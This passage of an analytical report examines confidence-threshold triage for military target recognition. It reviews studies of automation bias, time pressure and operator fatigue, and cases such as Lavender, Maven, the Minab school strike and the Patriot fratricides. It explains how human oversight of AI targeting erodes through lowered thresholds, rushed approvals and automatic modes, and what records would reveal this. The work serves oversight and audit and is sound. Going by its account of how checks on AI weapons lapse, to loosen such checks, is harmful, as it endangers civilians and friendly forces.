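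Holding fire is the easiest default to defend if the main concern is false engagements, but it can endanger a unit under attack. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) used a comparable default in a laboratory experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, and counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat". People with 5 seconds per bag did worse than people with 10, and were more likely to miss a weapon. The default may have contributed, since running out of time on a bag with a weapon counted as a miss.

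### How people do on the cases a machine finds hard

In the load model, the operator is equally likely to be right on every case. But triage sends operators the cases that the software classifies with low confidence, and those may well be harder for people too.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. People and an AI model had to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96 percent of the time on the ordinary mix, and the model about 97 percent. The researchers then built a triage system that deferred about 1 percent of photographs, and showed 80 of the deferred ones to 198 people recruited online.

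With no information about the model, these people were right 58.4 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Not all of the drop is due to difficulty, because they were different people from the original volunteers and the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Even so, an operator's average accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to accuracy on referred ones.

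People also tended to make the same mistakes as the model. Those who did not see its prediction were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5 percent of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

If a false alarm is weighted at 8 and a miss at 12, an operator who caught 60 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the others would justify a referral band of only 0.31 to 0.50. A reviewer should ask for hit and false alarm rates on referred cases, because a developer who uses rates from ordinary cases will overestimate what the operator adds.

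Bondi and colleagues mainly studied what to tell people about a referral. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9 percent, when people learned only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people took the message as a sign of a hard case and concentrated more.

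Seeing the prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People already agreed with the model on many of the photographs it got right, which left less room for correct predictions to raise accuracy than for wrong ones to lower it.

For a weapon, this suggests a screen that marks a detection as referred and asks for the operator's own answer before showing the model's label and confidence score, such as "tank, 0.64". Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results will hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise, so a military would have to test this with its own operators. Showing the score with the label may not help much. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that greater transparency made people more accurate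 in using the automation's advice, but information about its confidence did not.

### Following the machine on confident cases

In variants B and C, the operator also briefly sees detections the machine is confident about. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice (such as approving a false "tank, 0.96"), from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert (such as overlooking a real tank that the machine discarded).

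In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors of commission among future US Army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were shown pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

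The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| Result | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row probably understates the problem, because its percentages are shares of all these trials and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed just the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Their analysis took account of the cadets' better performance during practice, when cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent.

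Kahn and colleagues call the second row "algorithm aversion", meaning that people rejected correct advice from an algorithm. That reading seems doubtful. For cadets, the 44.4 percent represents 229 of the roughly 258 trials in which the advice was right. People who were right 77 percent of the time in practice can hardly have disagreed with correct advice in nine trials out of ten. Most of them had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust.

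The study also described advisers as high or low in "confidence", meaning that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is encouraging, since operators should trust a well-tested system more. But because the label described the adviser rather than scoring each aircraft, the result doesn't show whether cadets would treat a score of 0.96 differently from one of 0.64.

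The results are probably somewhat optimistic for a triage system. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator in variant C would normally see the machine's label first. The adviser was also wrong about half the time, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate, as developers would hope it is on high-confidence detections.

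Time pressure seems to make people rely more on a machine, but there is weaker evidence that it makes them accept more of the machine's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both faces belonged to the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7 percent of pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8 percent of pairs shown for 10 seconds.

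When the system was wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44 percent of its initial level with a 2-second time limit, 45 percent with 5 seconds and 31 percent with 10. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People were most likely to follow the system when they had been guessing, whether or not it was right.

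*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 28 trained pathology experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in images. Wrong advice from an AI overturned a correct estimate in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less.

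*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people check more carefully when lives are at risk. In its experiment, people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to rely more on an AI's wrong recommendations. The increase in reliance was only a trend, and the experiment was not about weapons.

A supporter of variant A might point out that people using the system in Hua and colleagues' study were right 78.9 percent of the time, much less often than the system alone. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. If the same happened with a weapon, having a human check confident detections could increase total errors.

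In variants B and C, an operator who checks a proposed attack can only stop it, so the check can't add a false engagement but can let a real target escape. Suppose the machine proposes to engage 700 objects as tanks, and 70 of them are not tanks. An operator who blocks 40 percent of the wrong proposals and 5 percent of the right ones prevents 28 false engagements and lets about 32 tanks escape. If each false engagement is given a weight of 8 and each missed tank a weight of 12, the check prevents 224 units of harm and causes about 378. With weights of 20 and 1, it prevents 560 and causes about 32. A reviewer therefore can't tell from overall accuracy whether a quick check is worthwhile, and needs to know how often operators block each kind of proposal.

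### Tired operators and rare cases

Kaza and colleagues let people rest between rounds so that tiredness would not affect the results. Operators on a long shift may do considerably worse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7 percent by late morning.

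Fixed thresholds do not account for changes in an operator's performance, and researchers have proposed two ways to adjust them. Mou and colleagues' software tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases when accuracy drops. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases a person has handled and assumes that performance rises during a short warm-up, then declines. Both methods beat systems that ignore such changes, but the tests used simulated experts.

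Adjusting the referrals is sensible if the only aim is to reduce errors, but it means the machine decides more on its own as the operator gets tired. A military that wants human judgment for its own sake would do better to replace the tired operator with a rested one. Mou and colleagues' method also needs to know whether past answers were right, and a unit may not learn for days what it hit.

Too few cases can also be a problem. Attention tends to fade during long, repetitive tasks, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. With a very good classifier, an operator might watch a quiet screen for an hour and then have ten seconds to decide a hard case. In Zhang and colleagues' model, this operator would still be fresh, because cases the machine handles cause no tiredness. Most laboratory tasks also keep people busy. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, for example, half the bags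 contained a weapon.

Operators who see only doubtful detections may also lose skill, because they get little practice with clear ones and may gradually forget what an ordinary tank or truck looks like on that sensor. But hard cases could be excellent training if operators learn the right answer afterward. None of these studies tested how seeing only rare, hard cases for months affects skill, so a developer who claims that operators will stay proficient should have evidence from repeated tests.

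One partial remedy is to mix randomly chosen confident detections and test cases with known answers into the operator's queue. This would keep operators in practice, measure their current error rates, and provide some of the data on confident mistakes that triage otherwise loses. But the added cases leave less time for referrals. If an operator can decide 10 cases in two minutes and 2 of them are for practice or testing, only 8 can be referrals.

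### How much of the outcome depends on the operator

Error rates show whether operators make results better, but not how much influence they have. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of influence and apply it to a simplified weapon system:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the system's final action, such as engaging or not engaging, and Y is all of the machine's output, such as its label. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the machine's output. The human share is 0 if the machine's output always determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

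For example, suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets and an operator makes the final decision on each. If the operator overrules the machine in 20 percent of cases, whatever the label, the human share is 0.72. At 5 percent it is 0.29. At 1 percent it is 0.08, so the operator has almost no effect on what the weapon does, despite having full authority over every engagement.

In Douer and Meyer's analysis, a perfectly rational operator's influence depends largely on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than twice the operator's, the human share of influence falls below 20 percent. At three times the operator's, the share is close to zero, because the rational choice is nearly always to agree with the machine. The share is higher if the operator and the designer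 weigh errors very differently, since the operator then has a reason to disagree with the machine.

This is a serious challenge to variant C. Even a conscientious operator may have little influence over confident detections if the machine is much better at recognizing them. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that this person may be blamed for outcomes they hardly affected. In their model, the operator's share is the same in the loop or on the loop, since the operator decides every case either way. But the model leaves out time, and an operator who misses the chance to veto has no influence on that engagement.

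*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that people's measured share of responsibility in a laboratory was usually close to the share the model predicts, except when less accurate people used an accurate system.

The measure shows how much difference people make, but not whether that difference is good. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. The measure's definition of a target also leaves out whether attacking it is justified. An operator might agree with the machine 99 times in 100 because 99 of the attacks were acceptable, and the one refusal could still be very important.

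An average share can also hide how triage divides the decisions. In the earlier example with ten detections, the machine accepts four and rejects two, and the operator decides the other four. If the operator engages two of those four and the scores don't predict which, the human share for the whole batch is about 0.41. But in variant A the share is 0 for the four confident engagements and 1 for the four referred cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past event, which would suit an investigation of one false engagement. Before the weapon enters service, a reviewer can ask for the human share in each score band and how often operators were right in that band.

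## Finding where the threshold sits during operations

Officials approve a threshold before any unit has used it in combat. A unit under pressure can later lower the threshold, or keep it unchanged and give each case less attention. A reviewer therefore needs to know what threshold the unit used and how many cases got a real human decision at that threshold.

No military is known to have released a record of the confidence thresholds it used in a war. The public evidence consists mostly of interviews, leaks, official denials and counts of targets struck, and the counts are little help in working out how anyone chose the targets. A reviewer with access to a program's own records could learn much more about the thresholds it used.

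| Pressure | What happens to the threshold | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for more targets | Someone lowers it or widens the definition of a target | Log of each change, with the time, the name and the reason |
| Too few reviewers | It stays the same, but operators approve nearly everything | Seconds per decision and approval rates, by score and by hour |
| Shorter warning times | Cases reach the timeout default before anyone decides | Time available for each case and the share that timed out |
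| Switch to an automatic mode | The system stops referring cases | Log of mode changes and the share of engagements never referred |

### Demand for more targets

The most detailed public account of a moving threshold concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to rate how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender used phone data, social contacts and similar records, and officers then approved the strikes, so it was not ATR in a weapon and most closely matches variant C.

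+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. The army then gave officers blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war.

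One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., described constant pressure to produce more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army used a broad definition, the software also marked police officers and civil defense workers.

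The 90 percent figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 people were above that threshold and 10 percent of them were wrongly marked. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 25 percent are wrongly marked. The list now contains 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 errors, or 17 percent of the total, but the only error rate on file is still 10 percent. A reviewer should compare the date of each accuracy test with the log of threshold changes and discount any test that came before a reduction.

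A log of score cutoffs would also miss other ways of loosening the rules, which changed who was at risk without changing anyone's rating. In a part of the investigation that Green Social Thought reprinted, an officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system one day, without orders, because attacks had dropped. B. said that officers could at first accept killing up to 15 civilians along with one junior militant, and that this limit fell to five and then rose again.

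B. also described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man. That check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not the error B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

### Which claims about Lavender are well supported

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a response to the Guardian, they described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people and supports parts of both accounts.

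| Question | +972's sources | The Post's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software score people? | Yes, from 1 to 100 | Yes, by likelihood of membership | No, it was a database |
| Did the rules loosen? | Yes, the cutoff fell on some days | Yes, officers needed less corroboration | Its legal policy did not change |
| How long did a check take? | About 20 seconds for junior targets | From three minutes to five hours | It gave no time, but required an independent examination |

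There is good evidence that the system used a score and a cutoff. Besides the anonymous sources' accounts, +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the commander of an Israeli military AI center described a system for finding "dangerous people" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The commander added that people make the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military had only a database, unless it was about a different system.

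The claim that officers lowered the cutoff on slow days has less support and rests mainly on B. The Post's sources did not confirm it, but they described a similar loosening. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. At the start of the war the army reduced this to one, and a soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration. Another source said officers at times had to confirm only that the target was male.

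Removing corroborating sources has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. If a rating and two human reports together gave a 97 percent chance that someone was a militant, the rating alone might give 90 percent. The software's cutoff would be the same, but the army would be attacking on weaker evidence. A reviewer should therefore ask for the corroboration rules and their dates as well as the scores.

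Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They cite the Post's investigation, but it supports them only in part, because it reports cases with hardly any check as well as checks of three minutes or more. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar defense by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe such tools as a very preliminary step before legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers look at a target.

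Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the threshold may still have moved. Commanders could have decided to accept lower confidence, in which case the change was policy and someone can be held responsible for it. Alternatively, an officer could have added 1,200 people without orders. The target list would look the same in both cases, and only a log naming who made each change could distinguish them.

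Staff shortages don't fully explain the short checks either. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target center early in the war. At 20 seconds per person, checking all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, or 41 minutes per soldier. Even at 20 minutes per person, it would have taken about 41 hours per soldier. This is a rough estimate, because not all the soldiers were analysts and they had other targets to vet, but it suggests that the demand for quick results probably mattered more than the total amount of work.

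### Too few reviewers

The US Maven Smart System is a better-documented example of how software can affect a targeting staff's workload. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources on one map. Image recognition models label possible targets in drone and satellite imagery, and people check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, and order the strike. Because a person makes that choice, Maven as CSIS describes it is closest to variant C.

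In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war that began on February 28, 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

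These numbers are well documented, but they do not show how long anyone looked at a target. A reviewer could calculate the average from two more figures:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each spends on review) / targets

If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of review. With 200 people, each would get nearly two and a half hours. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, and planners may have studied many of the targets long before the war.

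The little evidence on review time suggests that checks are short. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' time to review intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He gave no measurements. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer claimed that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. Assuming 40-hour weeks, work per target fell from at least 52 hours to less than five minutes. The executive's company sells the software, and other people may have checked the targets afterward, so the claim is about labor saved and doesn't establish how long human review took.

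Evidence on errors is also poor. In the mistaken strike described earlier, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

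Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, retired general David Petraeus said a person probably made the final decision. If so, human approval did not prevent the error. Staffing cuts and a surge in targets would fit the pattern of overloaded reviewers, but no public record shows how long anyone spent on this target or whether Maven gave it a confidence score. A higher threshold would have helped only if the score had reflected the age of the data.

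US Central Command, which runs the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated check could catch an error like the one at Minab if it compared the target with recent images, but it would add little if it relied on the same outdated records.

Earlier uses of Maven do not settle whether it reduces mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examines early US experiments with it in Somalia and finds that civilian harm increased, with no indication that the software had reduced it. This undermines the claim that such software makes strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, describes US strikes in Iraq whose targets Maven had helped identify, according to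 Central Command's technology chief. Local reports put the civilian deaths at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. None of these accounts includes the software's scores.

Within a program, a reviewer could learn much more by reading approval rates and decision times together. An approval rate of 98 percent may mean that operators approve proposals with little scrutiny, or that the software proposes very few bad targets. A useful test is to compare quiet and busy hours. Suppose operators approve 90 percent of proposals when they have a minute for each, and 98 percent when they have five seconds. If the proposals are equally good at both times, operators approve about eight more of every 100 when they are busy, even though the written threshold has not changed.

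That comparison can mislead if busy hours come during a real attack, when more detections are hostile. The reviewer should compare cases with similar scores and locations, and add the known-answer test cases suggested in the previous section. If operators also approve most of the deliberately wrong test cases in busy hours, their approvals are no longer much evidence about the target.

### Shorter warning times

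Adding staff does not help much when a missile may be on its way and an operator has only a minute to decide. The clearest official findings on this problem concern the US Patriot air defense system in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot classified objects by their speed and flight path rather than by a modern confidence score, but its criteria worked as a threshold for what counted as a threat.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the operators had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet because its path was changing.

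The board also concluded that the criteria, which covered many anti-radiation missiles found around the world, should have been much narrower to match what Iraq was known to have. A year later the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Iraq had not attacked coalition forces with any such missiles. Every object that Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile was therefore a false alarm, however closely it fit the criteria. This is an extreme case of the effect described earlier, in which a score loses its meaning as real targets become rare.

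Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that with so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected sometimes. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the Iraqi missiles had come a few at a time, among many friendly aircraft. Crews therefore had to work at a pace designed for heavier attacks than they faced. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

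People under time pressure sometimes override the machine, which can be just as deadly as deferring to it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A triage system would log such an error as an operator's decision on a referred case, so a reviewer who counted only the cases that people never saw would miss it.

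The reviewer should compare the time between the alert and the last moment when someone could still act, and the share of cases that ran out of time, with the same figures from the tests the developer used to set the thresholds. If operators had 30 seconds in testing but have 8 in the field, the published hit and false alarm rates no longer apply, and more cases will end in the timeout default. An average can hide very short times, so the reviewer should also ask for the times in the shortest tenth of cases.

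Recent US counter-drone policy is partly about speed, but so far more about the speed of officials than of operators. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on protecting bases and other sites in the United States. In it, Hegseth orders officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, and to cut the time needed to authorize tested software from months to days or weeks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a version dated November 5, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

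Neither article mentions a change to the confidence a system needs before it engages, or to the time an operator gets. Officials must record the risk of saying no, but neither article reports a matching requirement for the risk of saying yes. In threshold terms, they would be collecting evidence about missed targets but not about false engagements. Over time this could make lower thresholds look justified, especially for the time-critical defenses already exempt from senior review. A reviewer can correct the imbalance by asking for records of false alarms and near misses from the same sites.

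Drones endanger bases, and waiting months for a radio frequency does not improve human judgment. Cutting that delay could give operators more warning if better sensors reach them sooner. But approving software faster also leaves less time to test its confidence scores at a new site, where the mix of birds, hobby drones and real threats may be unfamiliar.

### Switching to an automatic mode

The fastest way to change a threshold is to stop referring cases to a person. On April 2, 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the battery to ready its launchers as a precaution. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to shoot.

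In Scharre's account, a combination of two settings moved the unit from supervised to automatic operation, and the person giving the order did not realize it would. A log of changes to the classification criteria would have shown nothing unusual. A reviewer therefore needs the history of every setting that affects whether the system can fire by itself, and should ask operators to explain what each combination does.

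A lost radio link can have the same effect without anyone changing a setting. Fortune (2026) reports that some drones must work without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals, and that both Russia and Ukraine use some form of autonomous technology. There is better public evidence of what these drones can do than of how soldiers use them. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller describes Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher as able to attack without human intervention, but notes that a person normally supervises their missions and that it is unclear whether either has attacked fully autonomously.

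It matters a great deal whether a person chose the target before the drone lost its link to the pilot. If the pilot selects a truck and the link fails during the final approach, the drone is finishing an attack that a person ordered. If the link fails first and the drone then finds a truck by itself, no person chose that truck. News reports may describe both as attacks by an autonomous drone, which makes it hard to say how common the second kind is.

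When a drone in a triage design loses its link, it can no longer send doubtful cases to a human operator. If its default is then to engage anything that scores above 0.50, the actual upper threshold under jamming is 0.50, even though the approval documents still give 0.90. In the earlier example with ten detections, that change more than tripled the expected false identifications.

To show whether an operator chose the target, the system should record when it last had contact with an operator, when it settled on the target, and the confidence score. If it settled on the target after the last contact, no operator chose it. These records are hard to collect because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, and it cannot transmit the records beforehand if its signal is jammed. The reviewer may have to rely on tests with jamming and on records from drones that return. A default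 of holding fire or returning home makes this gap in the evidence less dangerous, though it also means more missed targets.

The US military plans to use far more uncrewed systems and is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to lead the effort. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027, although setting it up requires authority from Congress. Its approved mission includes quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention how many drones one operator should supervise.

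The directive applies whatever the mission statement includes, so that omission doesn't mean the command will neglect human judgment. But if the number of drones grows tenfold and the number of operators only doubles, each operator will have a fifth as much time for each drone. Commanders would then have a strong reason to let the machine settle a larger share of cases without referring them to an operator. A single command could also help oversight, because it could collect threshold logs from many units in the same format and notice when one unit refers far fewer cases than the others.

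### Whether speed frees time for hard cases

Supporters of these systems would reply that faster software gives people more time to think. CSIS makes this case for Maven, which it says flags objects so that analysts can focus "where it matters most". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, the tools could save analysts a lot of time.

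Whether staff spend the saved time on judgment depends on how many more targets the unit takes on. Suppose a target used to need 100 hours of staff time, 97 for gathering data and three for analysis. Software then cuts the gathering to 9.7 hours, and the staff stays the same size.

| Increase in targets | Staff hours per target | Hours left for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90.3 |
| Fivefold | 20 | 10.3 |
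| Tenfold | 10 | 0.3 |

If the number of targets grows fivefold, analysts have more than three times as long as before to think about each one, but if it grows tenfold, they have only a tenth as long. If gathering became 100 times as fast, even a tenfold increase would leave about nine hours to analyze each target. The reply can therefore be correct, but reports of ten times as many strikes do not support it unless they include figures for staff and review time.

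Speed can also help without shortening anyone's decision. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircraft cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew that learns of a missile site 20 minutes earlier has more time to decide what to do. The officer also warns that analysts still have to know when to question the AI.

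How a military uses the saved time also depends on what its leaders want. One of +972 Magazine's sources thought verifying senior commanders was worth an officer's time, but was prepared to accept the machine's errors for junior militants. This saves time for important targets, but a target's importance to the attacker has little to do with how doubtful the identification is or how many civilians are nearby. According to O'Connor, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington by July that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list in Iran. There is no public evidence that they lowered a threshold in response, but the demand for targets described in Gaza began in a similar way, and a reviewer should look closely at the settings from such a period.

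To show that speed helps with the hard cases, a developer would need records from before and after the software arrived, or from similar units with and without it. The reviewer should define hard cases by something other than the confidence score, such as old imagery, nearby civilians or conflicting sources. If the claim is true, operators with the software should spend more time on those cases than operators without it, and refuse or correct more of the bad proposals among them. The reviewer should compare the busiest days separately, because time saved in quiet weeks doesn't help operators during a surge.

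The military would also have to check what it hit, including targets the machine classified with high confidence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Without those checks, a unit can know that its operators spent longer on cases but not whether they were right more often.

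## Judging the design against the US standard of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" that weapons must allow. Official US statements allow a commander to exercise this judgment hours before an attack, so triage does not fail the standard just because nobody reviews the high-confidence cases. But a good confidence score is not enough to meet the standard, because recognizing a tank is a different task from deciding to attack it.

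Variant C can meet the standard in most settings if operators have enough time and can see the target's surroundings. Variant A can plausibly meet it only where the commander can foresee nearly everything that would matter to the decision. Variant B's compliance depends on whether the veto works.

### What "appropriate levels" means

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an August 2018 US government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to the white paper, there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. On that view, officials could accept little human judgment about whether an object is a tank but require a lot about whether to attack it.

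The Congressional Research Service adds that the standard requires broad human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", including a decision that the use will be careful and lawful, but does not require manual control of the weapon. The service works for Congress and its reading is not a Department of Defense ruling, but the directive's text supports it. The department requires officials to verify before development that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planners often work before anyone knows which targets will appear.

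*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a similar US statement to the United Nations from May 2024. The main concern of that statement is that machines carry out what their commanders and operators intend.

Under this flexible standard, the appropriate level of human judgment depends on context, which Just Security says includes the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. A confidence score of 0.96 bears on one kind of failure, but it does not measure how much time there is or who is nearby. A developer who argues that a high score justifies little human judgment has therefore addressed only part of the context.

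The directive's main rule also concerns what the design allows. A separate rule requires the people who authorize or operate a weapon to use appropriate care. An operator who approves without looking, despite having a clear view and a full minute, is at fault, but the fault is in the design if it gives the operator only one second.

The pending defense bill might not settle whether the design meets the standard. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Senator Kelly's provision aims to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, but a commander who set the limits in advance could claim to have kept that authority.

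### Five tanks in a valley

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander orders the use of a triage system at 2 p.m. to stop an expected tank attack on a bridge. The order covers one model of tank, in one valley, until 4 p.m. The deferral thresholds are 0.20 and 0.95, and the system holds fire if the operator does not decide a referred case in time. Photographs taken at 9 a.m. showed no civilians in the valley. By 3:30 p.m. the system has found five objects.

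| Score | Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Parked beside a farmhouse where a family took shelter at noon | Confident |
| 0.98 | The crew is standing outside with hands raised | Confident |
| 0.97 | Driving toward the bridge with nobody nearby | Confident |
| 0.96 | The crew abandoned it two days ago | Confident |
| 0.62 | Firing at friendly troops from under a camouflage net | Referred to the operator |

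All five are tanks of the right model, so the software identified them all correctly. But the commander would probably want to attack only two of them, the one driving toward the bridge and the one firing from under the net.

### The case that triage meets the standard

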